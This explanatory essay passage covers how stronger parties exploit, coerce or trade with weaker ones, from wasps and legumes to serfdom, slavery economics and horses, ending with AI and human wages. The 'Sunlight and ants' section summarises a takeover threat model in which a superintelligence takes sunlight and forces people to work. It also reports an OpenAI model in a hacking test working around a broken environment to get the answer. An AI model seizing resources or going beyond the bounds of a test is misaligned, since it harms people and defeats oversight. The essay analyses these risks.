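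Some studies of single species also support the idea. *Intracolonial genetic variation affects reproductive skew and colony productivity during colony foundation* (2014) found that breeding was more unequal between more closely related pairs of termite queens. A female that starts a colony alone is twice as likely to die as one in a pair, so a subordinate should accept a small share of breeding in return for staying. Andrade, Miranda and colleagues (2016), in *Reproductive concessions between related and unrelated members promote eusociality in bees*, report that dominant orchid bees control breeding but concede part of it to both relatives and non-relatives.

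One reason for the weak results within populations may be that precise bargaining brings too little benefit. Nonacs compared hypothetical wasps that set each helper's share by kinship with others that followed a simple rule of joining only apparent full sisters and letting one wasp do all the breeding. The wasps that adjusted their shares always left more descendants, but often only negligibly more. If the senses or behaviour needed to recognize kin accurately reduce survival or breeding, natural selection may never replace the simple rule.

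### Plants that penalize idle bacteria

A strong party can also control a weaker one without evicting it, by adjusting what it supplies. Soybeans, peas and other legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in small swellings (nodules) on their roots. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant gives them sugars. The plant is stronger in that it controls each nodule's supply of sugar and oxygen, and the bacteria inside cannot move to another plant.

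The arrangement seems open to abuse because a plant usually houses several strains, and one that fixes no nitrogen could live on the plant's sugars while the others supply the nitrogen. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* (2017) adds that plants pick up rhizobia from the soil instead of inheriting them. The bacteria can therefore prosper even if their current host leaves few seeds.

In *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism* (2003), Toby Kiers and colleagues tested whether soybeans prevent this. They replaced the air around the roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen, so that bacteria that could normally fix nitrogen had none to fix. They did this to whole plants, half of a root system and single nodules. The bacteria prevented from fixing nitrogen reproduced about half as much as the others, and measurements suggested that the plant had reduced their oxygen supply. The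 researchers used a normally cooperative strain throughout, so the difference could not come from some other weakness of a defective strain.

In later experiments, reported in *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, pea plants could not keep out a strain that differed from a normal one only in its inability to fix nitrogen, but they penalized it after it had settled in. Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, divided the roots of pea plants and found that how a plant treats a nodule depends on how that nodule compares with others across the whole root system. The plant's treatment of its bacteria therefore depends on its alternatives as well as on how much nitrogen they fix.

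It has been less clear whether this counts as punishment, since a plant might simply send more sugar to productive nodules. Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025), in *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, found that another legume also activates defences against bacteria that don't contribute. Either way, bacteria that supply nitrogen leave more descendants, and the plant keeps a weaker partner productive without having to compel it.

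### Restraint without a promise

Soybeans and wasps can trade without foresight and without making promises that they, like a king, could later break. Each side's behaviour only has to leave it more descendants, on average, than the alternatives would. If plants that cut supplies to idle nodules leave more seeds than plants that don't, the trait spreads. Likewise, a tendency to let a helper breed a little will spread if dominants that have it keep more help and raise more young.

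A dominant animal's inclination to tolerate helpers gives them no lasting protection, because the dominant will tolerate them only in circumstances like those in which tolerance benefited its ancestors. Toleration can end quickly when a weaker partner becomes too much of a burden or contributes too little, as the mass evictions of banded mongooses and the fate of idle bacteria show.

Restraint can also evolve because fighting brings no net benefit, even when neither side concedes anything in return. Cant (2012), in *Suppression of Social Conflict and Evolutionary Transitions to Cooperation*, observes that in most models of animal conflict, a side that makes no effort gets nothing, so peace cannot last. This assumption fits a race to lay the most eggs, but it fits infanticide less well, because a female that kills no young may still have some survivors if her rivals cannot tell whose young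 are whose.

Cant therefore makes each side's share depend on the difference between their fighting efforts. Suppose two unrelated animals could raise 100 young and would share them equally if neither fought. If one uses 1 percent of the group's output to fight, it loses about half a young one, its share of the waste. When fighting has little effect on how the young are shared, that effort might win it only a quarter of a young one from the other, so neither gains by starting. Peace is even easier between relatives, because each is also worse off when the other loses young.

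When fighting is somewhat more decisive, the stronger animal fights and the weaker one does not. In one numerical case, the subordinate's effort is half as effective as the dominant's. The dominant uses 15 percent of the output to suppress the subordinate and ends up with about 52 young. The subordinate keeps 33, more than it would have if it fought back. The dominant stops there only because further suppression would leave it with fewer young of its own, so it has conceded nothing, even though it appears to be letting the subordinate breed.

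## When does a strong party force others to work instead of paying them?

The strong party here is a landowner or employer who can use his own guards or the law to stop workers from leaving, or to punish them if they do. He can get their work by force or by paying for it. Force saves on wages, but guards cost money and frightened people may work badly.

### Free land and unfree peasants

Between 1550 and 1650, Russia's free peasants became serfs, legally tied to a landlord. Domar (1970), in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*, traced the change to a shortage of labour.

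Suppose good land is free to anyone, and a person who farms it grows 100 units of grain a year. Nobody will work for a landowner for less than 100, so a landowner who hires people earns nothing from them. Now suppose the government gives all the land to a small class. The peasants have to work for a landowner, but they can still choose which one. A landowner who pays 60 will lose his workers to a neighbour who pays 70, and this competition pushes pay back towards 100. The competition ends only when the government forbids peasants to move. A landowner can then leave each peasant 30 to live on and keep 70.

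Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can exist together, but never all three. The American North had free land and free farmers, but few large estates. In Western Europe around 1300, serfdom was declining, but land was so scarce that landlords could live on rent. The strict version of the argument leaves out skill, capital and differences in soil. When these are included, a landowner with unusually good land can pay the going wage and still make a profit, so a few estates can survive on hired labour.

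Russia had plenty of land, and its government wanted a class of landowners. From the late fifteenth century Moscow was at war much of the time, and it reportedly had more than 300,000 men under arms during one of Ivan the Terrible's wars. Taxing free producers did not bring in enough to support such armies, so the government gave its soldiers land instead. But peasants were leaving for newly conquered territory along the Volga, and landowners competed for those who remained. The richest landowners could attract peasants with privileges and protection, so they favoured free movement. The soldiers could not match these offers and wanted the government to stop peasants from leaving.

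Free land does not produce serfs by itself, because peasants will become independent farmers if the government leaves them alone. Domar took the government's choice as given and admitted that this seriously weakened his theory. He still expected slavery and serfdom to be more common where land was free, as the Dutch scholar Herman Nieboer had found in 1900. But *A Comparative Study Of Slave Societies* (1977) tested common explanations of slavery on a worldwide sample of 60 societies, and the older theories did poorly. The order of events is also unclear in some places. In Poland-Lithuania, peasants moved to the empty lands of Ukraine at about the time that serfdom tightened, and Domar could not establish whether their departure was a cause or a result of serfdom.

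The aftermath of the Black Death is harder for the theory to explain. After 1348 the plague killed so many people in Western Europe that land became plentiful again, yet serfdom did not return. According to VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, the historians Postan, North and Thomas argued that the shortage of people helped to end serfdom because peasants could move to vacant holdings. But in Eastern Europe forced labour increased as the population fell, which the historian Robert Brenner raised as an objection to their argument.

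Domar conceded that his hypothesis was of little value for England after the plague. He considered whether landlords had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but legal wool exports fell from 12 million pounds in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400. He then turned to a political explanation. The plague had probably hit some estates harder than others, and landlords who had lost most of their peasants would have wanted to attract peasants from other estates. The landlords were therefore unlikely to agree on a law against movement.

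### How much force an employer buys

In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) offer an economic explanation of why scarcity can have opposite effects. In their model, an employer first pays for guards, weapons or anything else that makes leaving worse for the worker. He then proposes a wage if the harvest is good and a punishment if it is bad. She can accept or run away. If she accepts, she decides how hard to work, but the employer sees only the harvest, not her effort. She has no savings, so he cannot fine her.

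Suppose ordinary work brings a good harvest half the time and hard work brings one 80 percent of the time. A bad harvest is worth nothing. Without guards, the employer has to promise 40 after a good harvest to get ordinary work, or 70 to get hard work. If a good harvest sells for 110, he earns an average of 0.5 × (110 − 40) = 35 from ordinary work and 0.8 × (110 − 70) = 32 from hard work, so he settles for ordinary work.

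Now suppose he can hire guards to make leaving worse for her. Making it worse by an amount g costs him g²/40, so each increase in g costs more than the last. She will then accept terms that are worse by g. After a good harvest, he pays her g less. After a bad harvest, there is no wage to cut, so he punishes her more severely, which saves him nothing. She still has the same reason to work because both outcomes are worse by the same amount.

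The threat therefore saves him g only when the harvest is good. With ordinary work, his best threat is 10, which saves him 5 on average and costs 2.5. With hard work, it is 16, which saves 12.8 on average and costs 6.4. Guards raise his profit from ordinary work to 37.5 and from hard work to 38.4, so he now demands hard work. Force and effort rise together because someone who works harder succeeds more often, so the employer has to pay the wage more often and gains more from cutting it.

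The next table shows what he does when prices or the worker's alternatives change. If she has a better outside option, worth 10, he has to pay her 10 more after a good harvest to get the same work. The last column shows how she fares compared with the first row.

| Situation | Work demanded | Threat | Employer's profit | Change for the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guards, good harvest sells for 110 | Ordinary | 0 | 35 | 0 |
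| Guards, good harvest sells for 110 | Hard | 16 | 38.4 | −16 |
| Guards, good harvest sells for 100 | Ordinary | 10 | 32.5 | −10 |
| Guards, 110, and her outside option is better by 10 | Ordinary | 10 | 32.5 | 0 |

The guards raise average output from 55 to 88, but the employer gains only 3.4 while the worker loses 16. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that coercion always lowers the combined welfare of employer and worker in their basic model. The worker suffers all the harm from the threat, while the employer recovers only part of it through lower wages and has to pay for the guards. High output under slavery is therefore not evidence that slavery is efficient.

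When the price rises from 100 to 110, the threat rises from 10 to 16. A forced worker is thus worse off with a more productive employer, whereas a free worker often shares in an employer's success. A market in slaves therefore harms those already enslaved, because the most productive owners can pay the most for them and also use the most force.

If the worker's outside option improves by 10, she gains 16, because the employer also reduces the threat by 6. He doesn't hire more guards to hold on to her, because hard work from her has become more expensive. He settles for ordinary work, pays her less often and so has less to gain from cutting her wage. *The economics of child soldiering* (Blattman 2010) describes a related theory of why some rebel groups recruit children, in which able people have good alternatives and will run away if a group coerces them, so threats work only on those with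 poorer prospects.

These results depend on the assumptions that the employer cannot observe effort directly and that the worker has nothing to forfeit. If he could dictate how hard she worked, the amount of force he used would not depend on the price or on her outside option. The model also assumes that employers do not compete for the workers they coerce and that each pays for his own guards. In practice, many employers have relied on courts and police that others helped pay for.

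### Why scarcity can bind workers or free them

In this model, a shortage of workers reduces output, which raises the price of what they produce and leads employers to use more force, much as Domar expected. But the shortage also raises wages outside the coercive estates, which gives workers better places to run to and makes force less profitable.

In the example, the employer demands hard work and makes the larger threat if the value of a good harvest, minus any improvement in the worker's outside option, is more than 107. Suppose a fall in population raises the value of a good harvest on an eastern estate from 105 to 115 but improves the peasants' outside option by only 2. The difference rises from 105 to 113, so the employer raises the threat from 10 to 16. On a western estate, the same fall might raise the value of a good harvest from 110 to 115 and improve the peasants' outside option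 by 15. The difference drops from 110 to 100, so the employer reduces the threat from 16 to 10.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this is roughly what happened. When the eastern population declined, Western Europe was buying a lot of grain from the east, which kept prices high, and eastern peasants had few strong towns to escape to. Western peasants probably had much better alternatives after the Black Death. Their explanation is plausible, but they do not measure how much prices and alternatives changed in either region. Domar's political explanation could also account for part of the difference.

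Towns also matter because a runaway may end up with another employer who uses force, and then have to run again. If this happens to half of all runaways and employers typically make leaving worse by 10, running away is worth 10 less on average than a free job. If it happens to three quarters, running away is worth 30 less. One employer's guards therefore make other employers' workers easier to hold, so coercion can spread even if labour is no scarcer.

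A scarcity of workers can also discourage force when an employer has to pay for guards before he knows whether he will have anyone to guard. Guards are then a better investment where people are plentiful. This fits earlier research by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, who found that European colonizers were more likely to set up coercive institutions in densely populated places. The Caribbean fits Domar's argument better, since Europeans brought slaves to islands whose populations had collapsed.

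### Digging and pruning

Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, argued that a master would use threats for work that mainly takes effort, such as carrying ore, and rewards for work that mainly takes care. Pain can make people work harder, but the fear of it also makes them anxious and careless.

The silver mines of Potosí, in the Andes, followed this pattern. Unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were free. Many slaves in the gold mines of the Chocó, in Colombia, gained their freedom. This is also consistent with the pattern because, as Fenoaltea notes, they collected gold from loose deposits, where the work took more care than strength.

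Crops differ in the same way. Fenoaltea estimates that a slave in the American South worked with about $200 of property that was easily damaged by carelessness or malice, a quarter of the price of an average slave. On a Roman vineyard, the vines and other improvements per slave were worth about as much as the slave. A careless worker could do far more damage in a vineyard than in a cotton field, so a master risked less by driving people hard in a cotton field.

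Employers can also reorganise work so that it is easier to force people to do it. The National Humanities Center describes how plantations in the Americas replaced older methods with gang labour. Owners broke cultivation down into simple tasks that field hands performed in step while an overseer or driver watched. So the simplicity of the work was partly a result of slavery, as well as a reason for it.

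In *Slavery and Freedom*, Dari-Mattiacci argues that the choice between force and pay depends on how well a master can judge the work. If he can judge it well, a threat of punishment can make everyone work, and he seldom has to carry it out. But if he can't tell who is working well, he will often flog diligent workers by mistake and injure people he has paid to buy and train. Rewards then cost him less than punishment, even though he has to pay them when the work goes well.

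Roman masters gave some slaves money and freedom, and a few former slaves became richer than senators. Some free people sold themselves into slavery to get well-paid posts. In *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire*, Temin (2001) regards the frequent freeing of slaves as an incentive for them to cooperate. *Slavery and Information* (2013) compared Rome with the Atlantic slave societies and found that in both, slaves whose work was hard to judge were more likely to be freed.

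Another explanation, from Acemoglu and Wolitzky, is that force is a poor way to run a business that depends on workers learning its particular methods. A slave who learns a skill useful only to her present master makherself more profitable to coerce, so she has a reason not to learn it. She may even gain by damaging his equipment. A skill that would help her elsewhere protects her by improving her outside option.

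Skilled jobs often require care and training, and the quality of the work is often hard to judge, so the fact that masters rewarded skilled slaves does not show which explanation is right. However, Dari-Mattiacci's theory has the advantage of explaining why masters combined rewards with punishment in work that required care, and why some rewards were so large.

### Prosecuting workers in industrial Britain

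Employers who used the law to force people to work left better records than those who used guards. In Britain from 1351 to 1875, it was a crime for a worker to break a contract with an employer, and a court could fine or imprison him for it. *Coercive contract enforcement* (Naidu and Yuchtman, 2013) uses this law to test whether employers turn to coercion when labour becomes more valuable.

They looked at how prosecutions changed when textile, iron and coal prices moved for reasons outside the control of local employers and workers. Prosecutions rose when prices did. After the criminal penalties ended in 1875, wages rose more in counties that had seen more prosecutions, and also responded more to changes in the demand for labour than before. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in a *Robustness Report*, reproduced all the regression tables in the study, which checks the calculations but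 not their interpretation.

The rise in prosecutions fits the price effect in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. But a boom also brings workers better offers, which give them more reason to break their contracts, so prosecutions could rise even if employers became no more willing to prosecute. The wage results are stronger evidence that the law held pay down.

Naidu and Yuchtman argue that the law let workers accept lower wages in return for steadier ones, so not all of that lower pay was necessarily a loss to them. Suppose an employer pays 10 in good years and bad, while the market wage alternates between 14 and 8. If a worker could leave in every good year, no employer would want to pay him 10 in the bad ones, so he would get the market wage, which averages 11. A law that keeps him from leaving makes the steady wage possible, and a cautious worker might prefer it. This is a much milder form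 of coercion than slavery, since the worker chose to sign the contract.

Dari-Mattiacci cites estimates that slave labour in the American South was up to 70 percent more productive than free labour, though economic historians have long argued over such figures. Gang labour disappeared after the Civil War, and many freed people became sharecroppers, who farmed a plot in return for part of the crop. If gang labour had been efficient, planters should have been able to pay freed people enough to continue it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's explanation is that gangs had been profitable because owners did not have to compensate workers for the misery of working in them.

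### When it pays to free workers

An owner who cares only about profit will free his workers if the extra output of free workers is worth more than their extra cost. In the first section's comparison of trade and compulsion, where free workers produced 100 and forced workers 70, he would free them unless they could demand a wage above 85. If they could demand 90, he would keep them unfree, even though they would produce 30 less.

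Better technology does not necessarily persuade an owner to free his workers. It may raise what free workers can produce, but it is likely to raise their wages too. Domar points out that Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which separated the fibre from the seeds, made American slavery much more profitable. In Domar's theory, population growth is more likely to lead to freedom. As land becomes scarce, free workers' wages fall towards subsistence, so an owner gains almost nothing from being able to pay less. He can free his workers and live on the rent from his land, but they gain little, because he has reason to keep them free only while wages stay low.

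An owner might also sell his slaves their freedom. If a woman brings her owner only 15 a year as a slave but would earn 90 a year as a free worker, she could pay him 20 a year after her release and keep 70. Both would gain, as long as he kept his word and she kept paying. But in Rome and elsewhere, the law treated a slave's savings as the master's property, so he could take the money without freeing the slave.

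Slaves on plantations rarely bought their freedom. An earlier economist had cited two planters who allowed it, but Fenoaltea concluded that both were almost certainly the same man, John McDonogh. McDonogh's slaves were skilled workers who made bricks and built houses, not field hands. He also turned down $5,000 for a slave he had agreed to release for $600, which looks more like charity than business. His case therefore fits Fenoaltea's view that owners got more out of field hands by force than those workers could have earned and paid them if freed.

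Self-interest explains why masters freed some skilled slaves better than it explains why whole systems of forced labour ended. Domar found no good evidence that American slavery was dying out on the eve of the Civil War, and it took the war to end it. In Britain, wages rose most after 1875 where employers had prosecuted workers most, so those employers probably lost money when prosecution ended. The closest case to a self-interested release is England after the Black Death, where some landlords had reason to want other landlords' peasants to be free to move. These cases are too few to show how often owners have given up force for profit, but none is a clear example of employers as a class giving it up because paying wages was cheaper.

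## Does comparative advantage guarantee that the weak party is worth trading with?

A strong party will neither hire a weak one nor force it to work if it has no use for the work. Comparative advantage seems to guarantee that the work will be of some use. The economist David Ricardo set out the principle in 1817 with the example of England and Portugal. The post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* recounts that England needs 220 hours to make one unit each of cloth and wine, while Portugal needs only 170, yet the two can produce more in total if each specialises.

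The result holds however large the gap is. Suppose the strong party, here meaning the more productive one, can make 1,000 tools or 1,000 meals in an hour, while the weak party can make 1 tool or 4 meals. The strong party gives up one tool for each meal it makes, while the weak party gives up only a quarter of a tool. So the weak party has a comparative advantage in cooking, even though the strong party cooks 250 times as fast.

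If they trade at half a tool a meal, the weak party can cook for an hour and sell its four meals for two tools, twice what it could have made itself in that time. The strong party would need 14.4 seconds to cook four meals, but it can make two tools in 7.2 seconds, so it saves 7.2 seconds by trading.

Both sides gain at any price between a quarter of a tool and one tool per meal. To make four meals, the strong party gives up 4 tools and the weak party gives up 1, so each hour the weak party works creates a surplus of 3 tools. A single buyer who could dictate terms would pay barely more than 1 tool for the four meals. If many strong buyers competed for them while also cooking for themselves, they would bid the price up to nearly 4 tools, and the weak party would get almost the whole surplus.

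The gain from trade comes from the two parties being relatively good at different things. If the weak party could make 1 tool or 1 meal in an hour, each side would give up one tool to make a meal, and neither would gain from trade.

### What Ricardo's result leaves out

Dealing with the weak party also takes time. If ordering and checking four meals takes the strong party 10 seconds, it loses by paying half a tool per meal. If it takes more than 10.8 seconds, no price makes trade worthwhile for both. A wider productivity gap makes this problem worse. If the strong party became ten times as productive at everything, buying four meals at half a tool each would save it only 0.72 seconds, but ordering and checking them might still take 10.

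The weak party's hour is also valuable in this example partly because the strong party has a limited number of hours. Suppose the strong party can copy itself, and each copy costs $1 an hour to run. A copy can cook 1,000 meals an hour, so a meal costs 0.1 cents, and nobody would pay the weak party more than 0.4 cents for an hour's cooking.

Tools would also cost a tenth of a cent, so 0.4 cents would still buy four of them. But rent might not fall with the price of tools. If the land under its home rents for 1 cent an hour, the weak party cannot pay its rent by cooking, even though its comparative advantage has not changed. Comparative advantage therefore does not guarantee that the weak party will earn enough to live on.

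The strong party may also value the weak party's land more than the weak party's work. If the strong party could use the plot to make 10 tools an hour, it would gain more by taking the plot than by trading, which brings it at most 3 tools an hour, unless removing the weak party took too many resources. The first section makes the same comparison between trade and displacement. But if the weak party owned the plot securely, it could stop cooking and rent the plot out for up to 10 tools an hour. Whether valuable land enriches or endangers the weak party therefore depends on whether the strong party has to pay for it or can take it.

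*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* traces this difference to a premise of Ricardo's model, that each side owns itself and can choose to be left alone, so a country that would lose by trading doesn't trade. It gives the example of a dictator of England who conquers Portugal and decides what everyone there will make. He would still assign work by comparative advantage, because that produces the most, but he would also decide what the Portuguese got for it. A slave owner could use the same principle to decide who cooks and who cuts cane.

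Ricardo himself did not think that people would always be worth hiring. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe how he changed his mind about machinery shortly after 1819. He added a chapter on machinery to the 1821 edition of his *Principles*. In a letter that year, he wrote that if machines could do all the work labour did, "there would be no demand for labor".

### Horses and engines

For a long time, new machines made horses more useful. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on horses and automation, begins with the English canals built from about 1750. A horse could pull 50 times as much cargo on a canal as in a cart, so each ton needed far fewer horses. But transport became cheaper, and people sent so many more goods that total demand for horses grew or at least held steady.

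Railways then destroyed much of the long-distance coach trade. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833 only one did. But people and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

The internal combustion engine ended this growth. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* quotes an estimate that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924. The number fell more slowly on farms. Vision of Britain's *Generalised Categories for Horses as reported by the Agricultural Census* lists 1.09 million farm horses in Great Britain in 1901 and 784,000 in 1931.

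The US horse population had fallen 70 percent from its peak by 1950 and 85 percent by 1960. USDA's *Horses and Mules* gives the number of both animals on farms in the 48 contiguous states.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 11.6 million |
| 1950 | 7.6 million |
| 1954 | 4.1 million |
| 1959 | 2.9 million |

Tractors replaced horses gradually. Olmstead and Rhode, in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, describe a long period in which farmers used both, largely because early tractors could do only some of the work. In 1940 most farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. In a 1915 booklet, a tractor seller had assured farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs, and this must have looked right for decades.

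The essay on horse employment uses a hypothetical farm to explain why comparative advantage did not save horses. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or move 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or move 50 ton-miles. The horse gives up 5 ton-miles of transport for each acre it ploughs, while the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. If the farmer has three acres to plough, using the horse for one of them lets the tractor move another 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer does better without the horse.

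The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but cheaper food did not solve the problem. In a discussion below the essay, its author suggests that the other costs, such as stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's time, fell less and may have mattered more. According to the passage quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems, however, the wage at which every horse could have kept its job would not have paid for its food. In both accounts, horses could still do some useful work, but the work no longer covered the cost of keeping them.

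Most of the horses did not go straight to slaughter. In 1940, 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from American farms, but only 6 percent of them went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. That share later rose but never reached half. Many farmers kept their old animals, partly out of attachment, so numbers probably fell largely because farmers bred fewer replacements.

Horses never chose to trade with their owners and could not leave, so their decline does not contradict Ricardo. But it shows what can happen when a worker's output falls below the cost of keeping that worker. A horse that owned itself but no pasture would still have had to pay for hay and a stable out of its shrinking earnings.

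### Sunlight and ants

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* applies the limits of comparative advantage to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It responds to people who think such an AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. If the AI built a shell around the Sun to collect all the light, leaving a hole so that sunlight could still reach Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 ten-billionths of that light. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that does not give him a reason to pay.

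People might hope to buy the sunlight instead. Yudkowsky thinks this is like planning to get $77 from Arnault by selling him a cookie. Arnault would have to value the cookie that highly and be unable to get one for less elsewhere. Likewise, people would have to use the sunlight to produce something that the superintelligence valued more than what it could make with the same light. This seems unlikely if the superintelligence is better at everything, and Ricardo's result does not imply that people could do it.

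*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that even if people could make better use of the sunlight, the superintelligence could probably force them to work. It would then keep people alive because they were useful, as Bruno did with Angela, but it would not pay them.

The argument assumes that a superintelligence can take what it wants, has a use for nearly all the sunlight and does not care about people. Yudkowsky supports the second assumption by arguing that companies will keep training AI to solve harder problems because it is profitable, and that this training makes AI more persistent. His example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. During a test of its hacking skills, the program it was supposed to break into failed to start, so o1 found a way to start the program and get the answer. This is good evidence that training can make a model persistent at a task someone has set,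 but much weaker evidence that a future system would want unlimited energy for itself.

The third premise, that the superintelligence is indifferent to people, matters just as much. A person runs on about 100 watts, so keeping eight billion people's bodies going would take about 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence that wanted to keep people alive could easily do so. He doubts that anyone can build one that wants to, but he treats this as a separate argument. He establishes here that a large solar system does not protect people from an indifferent superintelligence.

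Grace (2023) responds to a common argument that advanced AI wouldn't trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks ants have plenty to sell. They could clean the insides of pipes, keep other insects off crops or mend cracks that people can't reach. People can't get most of this work by force.

She then estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and guesses that $5 would be enough to draw them away from foraging. Judging by how long meat ants take to strip a carcass, a colony that size could move about 70 grams a day. She guesses that a small cafeteria drops about 50 grams of crumbs a day, so the colony could keep the cafeteria's floor clean for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. The figures are rough, but ants should have a bigger advantage in places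 that people can't easily reach.

Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because the two cannot communicate. People can't tell ants what they want done or what they would give in return, and ants may lack the memory to keep their side of a deal. AI and people can already communicate, so this obstacle would not prevent trade between them.

Grace's estimate depends on ants being cheap to feed and on people having no cheaper way to do the work. If a small robot could clean pipes for $1 a day, nobody would pay the colony more than $1, which would not cover the cost of its sugar. People may face similar competition from machines. Grace expects people to have niche uses for a while, but concedes that they will eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to people.

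A weak party with no useful skills can still offer to get out of the way. If ants understood that leaving a kitchen would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, they would live and the householder would avoid the trouble of killing them. But the householder would never give them more than avoiding that trouble was worth. A party with nothing else to offer is like the side in Powell's model that is certain to lose a war. It can keep only as much as the stronger party would lose by using force.

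### Can people avoid the fate of horses?

In *What About The Horses?* (2025), Maxwell Tabarrok argues that people will do better than horses did. His first reason is that horses and engines were nearly perfect substitutes, meaning that one could replace the other at nearly the same rate in every job. He suggests that an engine 100 times as good as a horse at pulling a cart was also about 100 times as good at ploughing. AI, by contrast, might do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists. Even people with and without degrees are far from perfect substitutes for each other, so he thinks AI is unlikely to be a perfect substitute for people.

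Such differences make some trade worthwhile, but they do not guarantee good pay. In the tools and meals example, the strong party can replace 1,000 toolmakers but only 250 cooks, so it is not a perfect substitute for the weak party. Even so, once the strong party could copy itself for $1 an hour, the weak party could earn no more than 0.4 cents an hour. Tabarrok accepts that the price of what people make might fall faster than their output rises. The example of horses also shows that an imperfect substitute can improve. Brian Albrecht, an economist who rejects the comparison with horses, agrees in *You are not a horse* that if AI ever became a perfect substitute, employers would use only AI if it had any cost advantage, but he objects to taking that outcome for granted.

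Tabarrok's second reason is that better technology makes people more productive, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. This holds only if the machines people operate improve fast enough compared with the machines that replace them. The essay on horses includes a simple model in which people and robots compete for investment. With standard assumptions, wages hold steady if technology that helps people improves a third as fast as full automation. If automation improved by 10 percent a year, technology for human workers would have to improve by about 3.3 percent. If it improved by only 2 percent, wages would fall by about 2 percent a year.

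Finally, Tabarrok expects people to own the AI systems and to spend much of the income on things that other people make. He notes that Google has saved people a lot of time, but they spend most of the resulting income on things like restaurant meals and health care. This is probably his strongest reason, but it assumes that people control the strong party's income, so it would not apply to a superintelligence that kept what it earned.

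Tabarrok also names two ways his argument could fail, though he thinks neither is likely. Fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence might take many jobs without adding much to growth. Or people might spend most of their lives and money in virtual worlds where AI produces everything they want to show off.

### The cost of a machine replacement

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives a more exact limit on what people could earn. In the podcast *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin suggest reading the paper as a formal version of the argument about trading with ants, since even a superintelligence would have to choose how to use its limited resources.

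Pascual Restrepo assumes that we learn to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power. He calls this artificial general intelligence (AGI), and assumes that computing power then keeps growing without limit. Suppose a computer needs 10 units of computing power to do what an accountant does in an hour, and each unit could produce $2 of output elsewhere. Hiring the accountant for an hour frees 10 units, so her hour is worth $20. If a better algorithm needed only 1 unit, her hour would be worth $2.

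Her pay does not fall to zero just because a computer can do her job, since the computing power always has another use. But it does not rise with the economy either. In the simplest version of the model, total output is

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the amount of computing power, H is the amount needed to replace all human workers and A is what one unit of computing power produces. Total wages are A × H. In the next table, A is $2 and H is 100.

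| Computing power (Q) | Output | Total wages | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $400 | $200 | 50% |
| 900 | $2,000 | $200 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $20,000 | $200 | 1% |

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. On these figures, workers' share of output would be practically zero.

Restrepo explains why comparative advantage would not leave any essential work to people. If AI ran the power stations and only people grew food, the supply of power would keep growing with computing power, while the supply of food would stay the same and hold the economy back. It would then be worthwhile to use some of the computing power to grow food as well. This is consistent with Ricardo's principle, because when one country is much larger than the other, the large one may make both goods and set their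 relative price.

People may still do some work. Restrepo calls work supplementary if the economy can keep growing without more of it, and suggests crafts, hospitality and live performance as examples. He says that much of today's work may never be automated, which Fortune (2026) reported as the stronger claim that most human work won't be. The work left to people would pay less than the computing power needed to replace it costs, because otherwise employers would automate it.

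Pay could also fall suddenly. If computing power is plentiful but a good algorithm for some job is missing, the people who can do that job may earn far more than it would cost to run a replacement. An accountant might earn $60 an hour the day before the algorithm arrives and $20 the day after. If computing power is scarce instead, employers automate more slowly and pay changes gradually.

### Do workers gain or lose overall?

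Restrepo proves that wages as a whole would be at least as high after AGI as before it. Suppose some workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce $100 there in the old way. In a competitive economy that uses its resources efficiently, moving them there cannot raise total output, so they must already add at least $100 where they are. The model pays workers what they add, so their wages are also at least $100.

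The proof assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. A zone without AGI would also need land and energy, and Restrepo accepts that it might have to compete with the rest of the economy for them. Suppose people in the table's first row pay $50 of their $200 in rent. If rents rose in proportion to output, they would be $250 in the second row, more than everyone's combined wages. Restrepo expects AGI to increase the supply of land and energy, which would slow the rise in rents.

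Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, are less confident that workers would gain. They point out that rare minerals could limit growth whatever AI can do. They also doubt that workers would necessarily be paid what they add to output, because the owners of AI might gain overwhelming political power. If that happened, a worker who adds 4 tools might get barely more than 1, as in the example of the single buyer of meals.

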